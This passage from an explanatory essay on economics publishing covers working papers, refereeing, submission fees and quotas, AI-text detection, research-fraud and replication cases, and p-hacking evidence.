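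Ellison also estimated how many citations authors lose by publishing in a field journal instead of a top-five journal, allowing for an article's length, age, number of authors and place in the issue. For authors from the five departments, the loss fell from about 53 percent in the early 1990s to about 25 percent in the early 2000s, and the later estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For authors outside the ten leading departments, the loss went from 58 to 64 percent.

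Slow reviewing probably also played a part. Economists at the leading departments kept writing for the same field journals' special issues, which usually have tighter deadlines. Six of the field journals slowed by more than three months during the 1990s, and five of those lost a substantial share of their authors from the top departments.

Ellison concluded that the reduced need for peer review was probably the most important cause and that the slowdown probably contributed. The evidence is strongest for Harvard, since citations per economist at the other four departments fell slightly. Economists outside these five departments who had long publication records kept sending papers to field journals, so if fame let people skip those journals, it seems to have been their department's fame rather than their own.

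The changes were also modest. In 2008, the only later year Ellison checked, Harvard's output in the top five journals had not fallen further, but the other four departments were down to 5.1 articles each, from 8.2 a year in 2000–03. He worried that the process could reinforce itself. As leading economists withdraw, acceptance by a journal becomes a weaker sign of a paper's quality, which gives others less reason to submit.

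### The end of double-blind refereeing

WEAI's journals use double-blind refereeing, in which neither side knows the other's name. Under single-blind refereeing, the referee knows who wrote the paper. In the late 1980s the AER assigned submissions to one or the other at random. Blank (1991) reported that referees were more critical, and acceptance rates lower, when the referee didn't know the author. The AER then made double-blind refereeing its policy. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes Orley Ashenfelter of the AER, who believed the board of editors had acted because anonymity evidently changed decisions, even though the experiment didn't clearly show who was biased against whom.

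Even in Blank's experiment, 46 percent of referees in the double-blind group correctly identified the author. Search engines have made this much easier. Holm gave four postdoctoral researchers the titles and abstracts of recent working papers and paid them for naming the authors quickly. Using Google and Google Scholar, they identified every one, in 24 seconds on average. Referees may not bother to look, but all 44 AER articles in his sample had some trace online, if only on a seminar or conference page, at least five months before the journal's average acceptance date.

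The American Economic Association voted on 15 April 2011 to return to single-blind refereeing from 1 July, as its journals' editors had recommended. *AEA Drops Double-Blind Reviewing* (Klein, 2011) reproduces the announcement, which gave three reasons: search engines had weakened anonymity, maintaining it cost money, and referees who didn't know the author couldn't easily spot conflicts of interest such as consulting work. Inside Higher Ed reported that *Political Analysis*, a leading political science journal, was making a similar change.

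Blank's results suggest that the change would not favour the most famous departments. Authors at the top universities fared about the same under either system, as did those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities just below the top, and those outside universities, had lower acceptance rates when referees didn't know their names. However, her data come from a time when over half of referees couldn't identify the author. By 2011, staying anonymous meant not posting the paper and losing the readers, comments and citations that posting brought.

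### Papers that change or disappear

About two-thirds of the working papers in four major series eventually reach a journal. Baumann and Wohlrabe (2020), in *Vom Working Paper zum Zeitschriftenartikel* ("From working paper to journal article"), followed 28,877 papers from 2000 to 2012. RePEc's software linked 49.6 percent of them to a journal article and 3.9 percent to a book chapter. The researchers then searched by hand for 100 unlinked papers from each series and found 36 percent in journals and 9 percent in books. Combining the two steps, they estimated that 66.5 percent of all the papers had appeared in a journal and about 8 percent in a book, which left roughly a quarter untraced.

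The same calculation gives almost identical results for each series, although a sample of 100 papers makes each estimate rough. The series differ much more in how many papers reach the top five journals.

| Series | Working papers | In any journal, estimated | In a top-five journal, automatic links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER | 11,208 | 67% | 10.6% |
| CEPR | 6,831 | 66% | 6.3% |
| IZA | 7,018 | 67% | 2.4% |
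| CESifo | 3,820 | 68% | 1.7% |

Authors may have published some of the untraced quarter under new titles or merged several working papers into one article. Other authors gave up after rejections or never finished. Baumann and Wohlrabe couldn't say how many papers fell into each group, but even the newest were more than seven years old when the study appeared, so few can still have been waiting for a first decision. A reader who finds one of these papers usually can't tell whether referees found a fatal mistake or the author moved on. Authors don't have to withdraw an abandoned paper or explain why they stopped working on it.

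Old drafts stay online after a paper reaches a journal. Google Scholar listed an average of 10.7 versions of each AER article in Holm's sample, though software may have generated some of them. Authors also put the same paper in more and more working paper series between 2000 and 2012.

The differences between versions can matter. Ellison's final manuscript includes 2008 figures, so anyone who relies on the 2007 working paper misses the sign that other leading departments might be following Harvard. The NBER abstract of the congestion study states that working papers "significantly" replace journals in spreading research, but the journal version, Lusher (2023), drops that word and calls the evidence suggestive. The NBER's web page for Ellison's working paper now gives the details of the published article, but that doesn't help someone who copies an old estimate from another paper's literature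 review.

### Are slow journals harmless, then?

For a specialist following a well-known author, a journal's delay costs very little, because she can judge the draft for herself.

People outside the field, such as judges, reporters and civil servants, usually can't assess the statistics in a draft, and may reasonably ask whether independent experts have reviewed it. Yet reporters do cover NBER papers that no journal has accepted, probably relying on the reputation of the NBER or the author's university instead. Journal delays therefore hurt economists without prestigious affiliations most, because they must wait for publication before outsiders take their work seriously, and they are also the least likely to be invited to give seminars in the meantime.

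Journal publication is a burden even for famous authors, because they still have to answer the referees. Without that burden, economists at the leading departments would have had little reason to favour special issues and conference volumes over the slower journals. Some of the work they moved to those outlets would otherwise have gone through ordinary refereeing.

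## How do readers choose among so many working papers?

A labour economist who follows the NBER, IZA and SSRN sees dozens of new papers a week, and no editor has removed the weak ones. In an open first tier, readers have to choose for themselves, usually before they have read a page. They go by the author's name and university, the series, and whether the paper was listed in an email they happened to open. Its position in that email also affects whether they read it, though the position has nothing to do with the paper's quality.

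### First on the list

Until 2015 the NBER's Monday email listed new papers by working paper number, which depended on when staff finished checking each paper. Authors couldn't predict their papers' positions, and no one had ever asked the employee who compiled the list about placement. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues therefore treated the order as close to random in *It's Good to Be First* (2017). They compared papers within the same week's email, controlling for each paper's field and its authors' earlier output. They used 2,110 papers from 2013–14 to study views and downloads, and 2,018 from 2012–13 to study citations.

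The paper at the top of the list got 33 percent more views, about 30 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations. The increase in citations is the most surprising result, because citing a paper ought to take more thought than clicking on a link. It is also the least certain, with a plausible range of about 1 to 52 percent. Further down the list, views and downloads fell by about 1 percent with each place, although the last paper got a small lift. Citations did not fall in the same way.

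Specialists behaved much like everyone else. Being listed first raised views by 28 percent among subscribers with university addresses, compared with 34 percent among all subscribers in the same analysis. The advantage looked larger in weeks with more than 20 papers and smaller in July and August, when academics may be less busy, but these differences are within the margin of error. Feenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people skim the first few titles and then get interrupted.

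The NBER responded by shuffling the list. In September 2015 its president, James Poterba, told subscribers that each of more than 23,000 messages would list the papers in its own random order, according to his email, which afrakt posted in *NBER randomizes*. Every paper now comes first for roughly the same number of people. Subscribers presumably still skim, so the change evens out the advantage of being listed first but doesn't give anyone more time to read.

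### Crowded weeks

Shuffling the order of papers doesn't help when the list gets longer. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, by Lester Lusher, Winnie Yang and Scott Carrell, uses the number of papers that the NBER released each week to measure how much competition for readers matters. Papers from crowded weeks got fewer readers and less media coverage, and they later did worse with journals and drew fewer citations. Papers by prominent authors suffered too.

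Comparing papers from different weeks is harder than comparing papers within one email, because crowded weeks could differ in other ways. For example, authors might rush out weaker drafts before a conference deadline. The email-order study avoids that problem by comparing papers released in the same week, and it also suggests that readers run out of attention.

*Slow economists, crowding each other out*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about the research, asked whether less attention for each paper is necessarily bad. It needn't be, because if economists have a fixed number of hours for reading, they may skip the papers they would have found least useful. It does harm when good papers lose readers for reasons unrelated to their merit. A paper's place in the email was one such reason, and the number of other papers released that week is probably another.

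The effect on journal publication is more troubling for a two-tier system, because editors and referees are supposed to judge a paper for themselves, regardless of which week the NBER released it. Perhaps neglected papers received fewer comments and were weaker when submitted. Or perhaps editors favor papers they have already heard about. Either way, journal publication depends partly on the attention a paper happened to get as a working paper.

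### Authors outside the networks

Even a badly placed NBER paper has a large audience. Papers in the email-order study averaged 195 downloads. Feenberg and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Marco Novarese and Chris Wilson randomised the order of papers in announcements from RePEc, the open index. Papers listed first received more downloads there too, but the average was only five. The studies covered different papers and mailing lists, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but different methods are unlikely to explain all of a nearly fortyfold gap.

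Someone with an hour a week to read does well to start with NBER papers, which have reached the top-five journals more than four times as often as IZA papers. But part of that record may come from the attention NBER papers get, since comments and seminar invitations can improve a paper's chances at journals. Economists with neither an NBER affiliation nor an affiliated coauthor miss that audience, and the success of NBER papers makes it seem more sensible to ignore everyone else's.

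Readers who filter by affiliation also miss the exceptions, the strong papers by unknown authors. Journals are better at finding these, at least for papers the editor sends to referees, because a referee has agreed to read the manuscript whoever wrote it.

Software may eventually do some of this sorting. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie 2026) cites tests in which large language models could tell stronger economics papers from weaker ones. In one set of tests, showing the model the authors' names and affiliations influenced its scores, though a separate study in finance found that affiliation had little effect. It would be sensible to remove the names before using such a filter.

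### Has AI multiplied the papers?

If AI tools let economists write papers much faster, readers will have even less time for each one. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* (June 2026), Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of the Yale School of Management looked for a surge in papers and mostly didn't find one. He compared annual growth before and after 2024, because the number of papers had been rising long before AI.

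| New papers in | Growth per year, 2022–24 | Growth per year, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| NBER series | 5% | 9% |
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |

SSRN showed the clearest acceleration, but the data are poor. Goldsmith-Pinkham reconstructed its totals from a handful of archived web pages, and he calls this his softest evidence. The total number of economics and finance papers on the site had been growing by roughly 5 percent a year and recently sped up to about 10 percent, which means new papers are arriving at about twice the old pace. If the figures are right, SSRN, the dominant open site for economics, has changed much more than the NBER has.

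Fourie also found that open and restricted series grew at different rates. In the year to June 2026, new economics papers on arXiv rose by about a third, while the NBER's output was roughly flat. Goldsmith-Pinkham's 9 percent for the NBER is an average over two years, so both counts could be right if most of the growth came in the first year. The NBER's output may have stayed flat because its affiliates don't want to put their names on twice as many papers, and the series isn't open to the people who might.

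By 28 September the growth was clearer. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found substantial growth in the latest working paper numbers, though it was uneven across outlets. The submission data he had obtained from journals and conferences were less dramatic. A friend had written to him in horror about 44 new NBER papers, but the email-order study includes a week with 45 papers in 2013 or 2014, years before ChatGPT was released.

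Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown much faster than submissions in economics. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that economists lack the same rush of new research questions, and that having to present and defend their work in public discourages them from submitting papers they barely understand. Seminars may therefore keep a few such papers out of the first tier, but they do little to deter authors who never present at them.

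### What the detector measures

Economists could also be using AI to write roughly as many papers as before. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran NBER and arXiv economics papers through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged almost none of the papers from 2022. By the summer of 2026, it flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the NBER papers. The sharp rise began in 2025.

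Pangram's makers train a neural network to tell human writing from AI writing, using pairs of texts. They take a passage that a person certainly wrote, such as one from before 2020, and ask a language model to write its own version. They then test the network on human writing it hasn't seen, add the passages it got wrong to the training data and train it again. They also set a high threshold for calling anything AI, because a false accusation does more damage than a miss.

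A paper counts as containing AI text if the detector flags even one window. A 12,000-word paper has 40 windows, so if the detector wrongly flagged one human-written window in a thousand, about 4 percent of entirely human-written papers of that length would count. The near-zero result for 2022 suggests that the actual error rate is lower, at least for the way economists wrote then.

A flagged passage doesn't show whether AI did the research or only tidied up one paragraph of the introduction. The detector also checks only prose, so an unflagged paper may still rest on code that AI wrote. The results therefore don't show that AI wrote a quarter of NBER papers. Independent tests had already found that Pangram's detector rarely flags human writing, but Goldsmith-Pinkham produced these results himself and disclosed that Pangram had given him $5,000 of free use for the research.

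Readers usually can't find out from a paper how its author used AI. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 NBER papers issued since 2018. The share disclosing AI use had risen from zero to about one in twenty, far below the one in four that the detector flagged. Many authors may not think light editing deserves a mention, so the gap needn't mean that they are hiding anything.

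Journals also have different rules for disclosing AI use. The American Economic Association asks for a brief description even of AI editing, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham.

### More submissions, and smoother ones

The best evidence of how AI affects a journal comes from *Organization Science*, in the neighbouring field of management and organisation research. Its editors examined 6,957 submissions over five years, including two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that submissions had risen by 42 percent since the release. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, notes that the increase came largely from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and that editors were much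 more likely to desk reject these.

The rise in submissions doesn't by itself prove that AI caused it, since there was no comparable journal whose authors lacked access to ChatGPT. The connection is more convincing because most of the growth came from AI-heavy manuscripts. But the editors used the same detector as Goldsmith-Pinkham, so any errors it makes would affect both studies. A management journal that charges little or nothing could also attract papers that an economist facing a $300 fee wouldn't submit.

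The editors also found AI text in more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews. Those reviews were harder to read and discussed the data less. Editors who receive more papers and less useful reviews will find it harder to evaluate the papers, which the working-paper tier can't do.

The extra submissions to *Organization Science* tended to be badly written, but the opposite seems to be happening at the top of economics. Stefanie Stantcheva, an editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, has noticed more polished text and different figures in the papers she receives, according to an Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Clean prose used to be a rough sign that an author had taken care, and a reader could check it in a minute without knowing who wrote the paper. If anyone can now produce clean prose, hurried readers will probably rely more on authors' names.

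That would hurt unknown authors, but AI editing also helps some of them. A good economist who writes awkward English can now use it to avoid losing readers in the first paragraph. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Charging authors to submit

Journals can discourage submissions by raising their fees. The *Journal of Political Economy* will charge as much as $500 a paper in 2027 to discourage "slop", according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. A guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, lists the current fees as $250 and $125, so the highest rate would double. At a journal that accepts 6 percent of submissions, about the average for the top five, a $500 fee comes to more than $8,000 per accepted paper. A well-funded department can afford that more easily than a lecturer who pays out of her salary.

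Submission fees are common only among the highest-ranked economics journals. Fourie checked the 500 highest-ranked journals that accept unsolicited papers and found that 113 charged a fee in July 2026, including 34 of the top 50 but only one of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. He collected the data with AI search agents, and a second automated search gave different results on whether five of 146 journals charged a fee, so the totals may be slightly off. Of the 32 journals whose fees he could compare with 2019, 23 had raised them and one had lowered them.

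Many of these fees weren't meant as filters. The *Economic Journal* introduced one in 2019 to meet rising operating costs, according to the Royal Economic Society's *Submission fee policy*. But a fee can discourage authors whatever its purpose. The *American Economic Review* charged members $100 and everyone else $200 in 2015, and $200 and $300 by 2020. Submissions fell, and in 2025 they were still below their 2018 peak. Goldsmith-Pinkham thinks the higher fee may be one reason, which would mean editors can substantially reduce submissions by raising fees. But the pandemic came at the same time, and he can't separate the two effects.

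The economic argument for a submission fee is that authors won't pay to submit a paper that has no chance of acceptance. One weakness Fourie points out is that a fee selects the authors who most value an attempt at the journal, and they may not have the best papers. Someone facing a tenure decision may pay for a long shot that a more secure colleague would skip.

Second, an author put off by one journal's fee can submit to another. Suppose there are five levels of journal and a rejected author tries the next one down with probability *r*. A paper then generates, on average, this many submissions:

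1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴

If half of rejected authors try again each time, a paper is submitted 1.94 times on average, compared with five times if all of them do. A fee at a top journal reduces the profession's total refereeing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that use fewer referees. Otherwise it shifts some of the work from the *Journal of Political Economy* to a journal with less money to handle it.

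Fourie found 88 journals that report trying to protect poorer authors by waiving fees for those in low-income countries. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* began charging a €100 submission fee in February 2026 and waives it only if every author is based in a low- or middle-income country, according to the European Economic Association's *Introduction of JEEA Submission Fee* (2026). Waivers based on country don't help an unemployed PhD in Chicago. *Econometrica* does have a student rate, which the Econometric Society set at $50 for 2025, compared with $125 for regular members.

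Fourie cites a 2023 study of accounting and finance, which found that submission fees narrowed the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources. His own census can't show how many economists are deterred by fees or how good their papers were. Refunds wouldn't solve the problem, because authors who can't afford the fee upfront still couldn't submit.

### Limiting submissions instead

A quota limits how many papers each author may submit. It costs no money, and it forces prolific authors to choose among their own manuscripts. Lawford compares fees and quotas in a mathematical model. Many authors are overconfident about the quality of their papers, but a quota only requires them to rank their own papers correctly.

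Suppose that every author has eight manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the journal can review an average of two per author. Half the authors feel the cost of a fee twice as strongly as the others, though their papers are equally good. In Lawford's model, a fee high enough to hold submissions to that level stops the more cost-sensitive half from submitting anything, while the other half submit four papers each.

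| | Papers from each cost-sensitive author | Papers from each other author | Average quality reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Quota of two | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |

The quota does better because every author submits their best two papers, while under the fee half the authors submit their best four and the rest submit none. This result depends on the fee deterring some authors more than others. If it deterred everyone equally, the fee would do slightly better, because an author with three excellent papers could submit all three and an author with none could stay away. A fee also does better if the authors most willing to pay it have better papers on average. Real quotas also need a rule for coauthored papers, or large teams could get around the limit by submitting each paper under a different member's name.

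Fees and journal quotas protect referees but do little for people reading working papers, because an author can still post a manuscript that she would never pay $500 to submit. Limits on posting help readers more directly. Lawford reports that from 1 October 2026, arXiv allows each submitter, regardless of affiliation, two new papers a month across all subjects, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. Few economists finish papers that quickly, so the limit should mainly restrain people who produce them in bulk.

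## How far can a working paper be trusted, and what does peer review add?

Readers of a working paper rely almost entirely on its authors to know where the data came from, which observations they dropped and what their code did. Journal readers rely on them almost as much, because referees rarely see a manuscript's data or code. Two famous economics papers had errors in this part of the work, and neither had passed ordinary refereeing when reporters and politicians took it up.

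### A student's paper on AI and discovery

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv in November 2024. He described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, some of whom used an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, he reported that teams with the tool produced 44 percent more new materials, filed 39 percent more patents and generated 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it.

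The *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered the paper, according to Futurism. It apparently also reached the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the service's report of 27 March 2025, on how generative AI is changing work, among its documents on the case.

By then MIT had been examining the paper for weeks. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors whom Toner-Rodgers had acknowledged in a footnote, had come to doubt the research and told the university, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because Toner-Rodgers, who had left MIT, hadn't followed its instruction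 to request that himself. MIT cited student privacy law and didn't disclose the review's detailed findings, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether he invented the data.

Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which MIT also alerted. No refereed journal had published the paper, but we can't credit referees with stopping it. MIT reported no decision by the journal, and the doubts MIT described came from Acemoglu and Autor.

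MIT's statement came six months after the posting, about a quarter of the time a leading journal typically takes to accept a paper. Early circulation spread the findings, but it also brought them to people who could question them.

A referee might notice that a result looks too neat, but she can't inspect the company's records. None of the large studies discussed below measured how often referees catch invented data, so there is little reason yet to treat refereeing as protection against fraud.

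### Growth in a time of debt

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated *Growth in a Time of Debt* as an NBER working paper in January 2010. The AER printed it that May in its *Papers and Proceedings* issue, which collected short papers from the American Economic Association's annual meeting and didn't put them through ordinary refereeing. Anyone who saw only the AER's name in a footnote could easily have assumed the paper had been refereed in the ordinary way.

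Reinhart and Rogoff studied 20 advanced economies since the Second World War and reported average growth of −0.1 percent a year in those whose public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Pollin, who later criticised their paper, writes that it gave intellectual support to austerity policies in the United States and Europe. He names the congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among those who cited it.

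Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and two professors there tried to reproduce the result from publicly available data and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent them the working spreadsheet, which let them come close to the published figures. The team found that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded available data, weighted the countries inappropriately and made coding errors, including a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the average for 1946–2009 as 2.2 percent.

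As an invented example of the weighting, suppose one country spent a single year above the debt threshold and shrank by 8 percent, while another spent 19 years there and grew by 2 percent a year. Average growth is −3 percent if the two countries count equally, but 1.5 percent if the 20 years do.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended their other choices. Pollin (2014) was still answering critics the next year in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. Ordinary referees might have questioned the weighting, but they probably wouldn't have found the faulty formula, because a finished table doesn't show it.

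Herndon and colleagues also released their correction as a working paper, in April 2013, months before the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* published it. The abstract already included the 2.2 percent figure. The original figure had gone uncorrected for three years because almost no outsiders had the spreadsheet. Once somebody did, news of the error spread quickly through the first tier.

### Errors in refereed articles

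Full refereeing doesn't remove coding errors either. The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published work, had teams check 110 articles (79 in economics and 31 in political science) that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the final version of the project's paper, published in *Nature*, reports coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, and in 26 percent of those in economics. Some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations or mislabelled who received the treatment they were studying. Others had used a different statistical model from the one described in the article.

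Many of these errors didn't change the conclusions. The teams also checked whether results were reproducible, meaning that the authors' own data and code produce the published numbers, and 85 percent passed. The teams fixed broken file paths and missing software packages rather than counting them as failures.

A result is robust if it holds when the same data are analyzed in other reasonable ways. Among estimates that were originally significant at the 5 percent level, 72 percent remained significant with the same sign when reanalyzed. The rate fell to 64 percent when a team changed the sample and to 45 percent when it changed how the outcome was measured, though the last figure is based on only 96 tests.

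The 72 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because an estimate can lose significance by moving only slightly across the threshold. The median reanalysis found an effect 99 percent as large as the published one, and only three studies lost all their significant results. But more experienced teams found less robustness, so the figure would probably have been lower if all the teams had been that experienced. The journals were also unusually strict about data and code, so the results are close to a best case.

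The project shows that many errors survive refereeing, but it has no comparison group of unreviewed working papers, so it can't show how many errors referees removed.

### The Economist's test of accepted papers

More recently, *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company founded by the economist Ben Golub that sells automated checks of research papers. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026 and examined them with several leading AI models. A human reviewer then briefly checked them for serious errors. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, the exercise flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten contained at least one grave error.

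That is about 42 issues per paper, so most must have been minor, such as a mismatch between a table and the text. The grave errors deserve more attention, but also more caution, because Refine has a commercial interest in showing that journals miss things, the human check was brief, and the article reports no replies from the authors. The Institute for Replication, by contrast, sent its reports to the original authors, and about two-thirds of its teams thought the exchange had improved their work. Even if all ten verdicts are right, with a sample of 100 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

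Some of the errors may never reach print, because journals with data editors typically check the code of accepted papers before publication. Still, if ten in a hundred papers accepted by the most selective journals contain serious errors, acceptance does not prove that a paper is correct.

The same article describes a worse result for AI-written papers, whose growing number makes checking more urgent. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner used an AI verifier on 1,000 papers from a project in which AI agents evaluate public policies, and 842 had at least one severe error. The two checks used different methods, so comparing them doesn't give a precise ratio of human to AI errors.

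Journals still need referees even when AI can help check papers. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University tried AI on economic theory papers and found that it made suspected flaws easier to check, but that finding them still took human judgement.

### Selective reporting starts before submission

A paper can have honest data and correct code and still mislead, if its authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Economists judge most estimates by a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. Results in published economics papers pile up just inside these thresholds, though they shouldn't, because a p-value of 0.049 is hardly better evidence than one of 0.051.

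The pile-up could come from journals preferring significant results (publication bias) or from authors adjusting their samples and methods until a result is significant (p-hacking). To separate the two, *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) followed submissions from 2013 to 2018 through the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading field journal. It used 20,206 test statistics from the main tables of 543 papers: 171 desk rejections, 210 rejections after review and 162 acceptances. The data include the first and final drafts of each accepted paper.

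The pile-up was already present in the submitted papers. The table shows what happened after submission by comparing, in percentage points, the share of estimates close to a threshold that just cleared it.

| Comparison | 10 percent threshold | 5 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected papers, against papers sent to referees | +14 | 0 |
| Papers with a strongly positive referee report, against a negative one | +5 | +9 |
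| First drafts of accepted papers, against final drafts | +1 | +2 |
| Accepted papers, against all rejected papers | −6 | +5 |

Only the 14-point gap is statistically significant in these simple comparisons. Editors were rejecting papers with barely significant results, possibly because those papers also had other weaknesses. The gap is still 12 points after accounting for the editor, the research method and the authors' records, but in a narrower band around the threshold it shrinks to about 8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

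Referees, by contrast, gave more favorable recommendations to papers whose results just cleared the 5 percent threshold. With every control included, that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence. The journal's review process as a whole made no clear difference to the pile-up of results just past the threshold.

One journal can't represent all of economics, and many of these papers had probably been rejected elsewhere, so earlier editors and referees may have influenced them. Rounding can also distort the tests. An estimate printed as 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a ratio of exactly 2, just past the 5 percent threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be lower. After a correction for rounding, most of the formal tests no longer detected p-hacking among submissions, but the desk-rejection result remained.

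de Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, reran the study. They found some results sensitive to statistical choices and to dropping papers with many estimates, but they confirmed that desk-rejected papers show more bunching and that first and final drafts look alike. The original authors, in their *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment*, welcomed the exercise and clarified a minor point about sample sizes.

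Many economists admit to selective reporting. In an anonymous survey by Brodeur and colleagues, about half of the applied microeconomists said they had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had tried. Around a quarter had changed a hypothesis to fit the results, and 18 percent had excluded or recategorised data after seeing how doing so affected the results. In the previous five years, roughly 30 percent had stopped a study or held back a paper after finding no effect.

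Those abandoned studies distort both tiers, because a reader can't find a null result that nobody wrote up. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, followed 221 survey experiments from the proposal stage. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) estimates that significant results from laboratory experiments in economics are more than thirty times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The estimate uses only 18 papers from two leading journals and doesn't separate researchers' choices from editors'.

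A pre-analysis plan tackles the problem earlier, because researchers write down their outcomes and methods before they see the results. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. GLO's *Do pre-registration and pre-analysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias?* describes a study of 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published between 2018 and 2021. Registering a trial in advance made no meaningful difference on its own, but trials with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

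AI could make selective reporting worse, since an agent can try hundreds of specifications in an afternoon. A paper by such agents may need more robustness checks than any referee could read. According to the Hindustan Times, Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculate that it would need about 7,000, compared with 50 for a paper by a human author.

### From first draft to print

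At the *Journal of Human Resources*, the main estimates in accepted papers seldom changed between first submission and final draft. In *Methods Matter*, a study of more than 21,000 tests in 25 leading journals, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) also compared working papers with their published versions and found no evidence that the revise-and-resubmit process reduced p-hacking. Kranz and Pütz, in a comment on *Methods Matter*, questioned how much p-hacking the study had detected. Once they corrected for rounding, the evidence at the 5 percent threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences, a common method that compares how an affected group and an unaffected one change over time.

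These studies cover papers that journals accepted, but someone reading a working paper can't know whether it will be accepted. The *Journal of Human Resources* accepts 6 percent of submissions, although about 59 percent of the rejected papers in the sample were later published elsewhere. Readers can't use p-values to predict which papers will be accepted, since those of accepted and rejected papers looked much the same.

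Individual papers can also change a lot even when the average change is small. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, findings, and especially interpretations, change between the working paper and the published version, sometimes dramatically. A policymaker who relies on a single draft could therefore be misled, even if most drafts are reliable.

Referees ask for a lot of work that doesn't change the main estimate, much of it robustness checks and secondary analyses. Brodeur and colleagues didn't collect these checks and analyses, which are still useful because they can show when a result fails.

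Referees also comment on the writing, but the improvement seems to be small. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) compared social science preprints with their published versions and found that review had a limited effect on content. It also cites a medical study in which doctors scored manuscripts before and after review. The scores rose modestly, mostly because authors better discussed the certainty and general relevance of their findings. Another study found marginal gains in how fully biology papers reported their methods.

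Clearer caveats help outsiders most, since specialists can often supply them themselves. But modest gains don't obviously justify two years of work, and the evidence on extra rounds of review is mixed. *Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive at the Margin?* found no gain in citations from rounds after the first.

### Deciding which papers matter

Editors and referees also sort papers by importance, and here the evidence is more favourable. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Card and DellaVigna showing that desk-rejected papers receive fewer citations than papers rejected after review, other things being equal. So editors can get some idea from a quick reading of how useful other economists will find a paper.

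Peer review may also favor papers by well-known authors. Huber and colleagues showed reviewers the name of only one of a paper's two authors. Of the reviewers who saw the Nobel laureate's name, 20 percent recommended acceptance, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those who saw the name of his little-known junior coauthor. A journal that ranks papers partly by their authors' reputations gives readers less information than they think, because they could already see the names on the working paper.

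Prestigious journals may publish somewhat sturdier results too. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate the main claim of 324 finance and accounting papers, both articles and working papers, under many combinations of defensible analytical choices. On average, only 25 percent of the combinations gave a result with the same sign as the original and significant at the 10 percent level. Among papers that studied the same event, this share was 8 percentage points lower for articles outside two standard lists of leading business journals than for articles in the top finance, economics and accounting journals.

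That difference is only borderline significant, and the top journals could have chosen more reliable papers without improving any of them. *Methods Matter* looked for p-hacking and found no evidence that the top five economics journals differed from the rest. Publication in a famous journal is good evidence that economists found a paper interesting, but much weaker evidence that its estimate is right.

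### What data and code rules add

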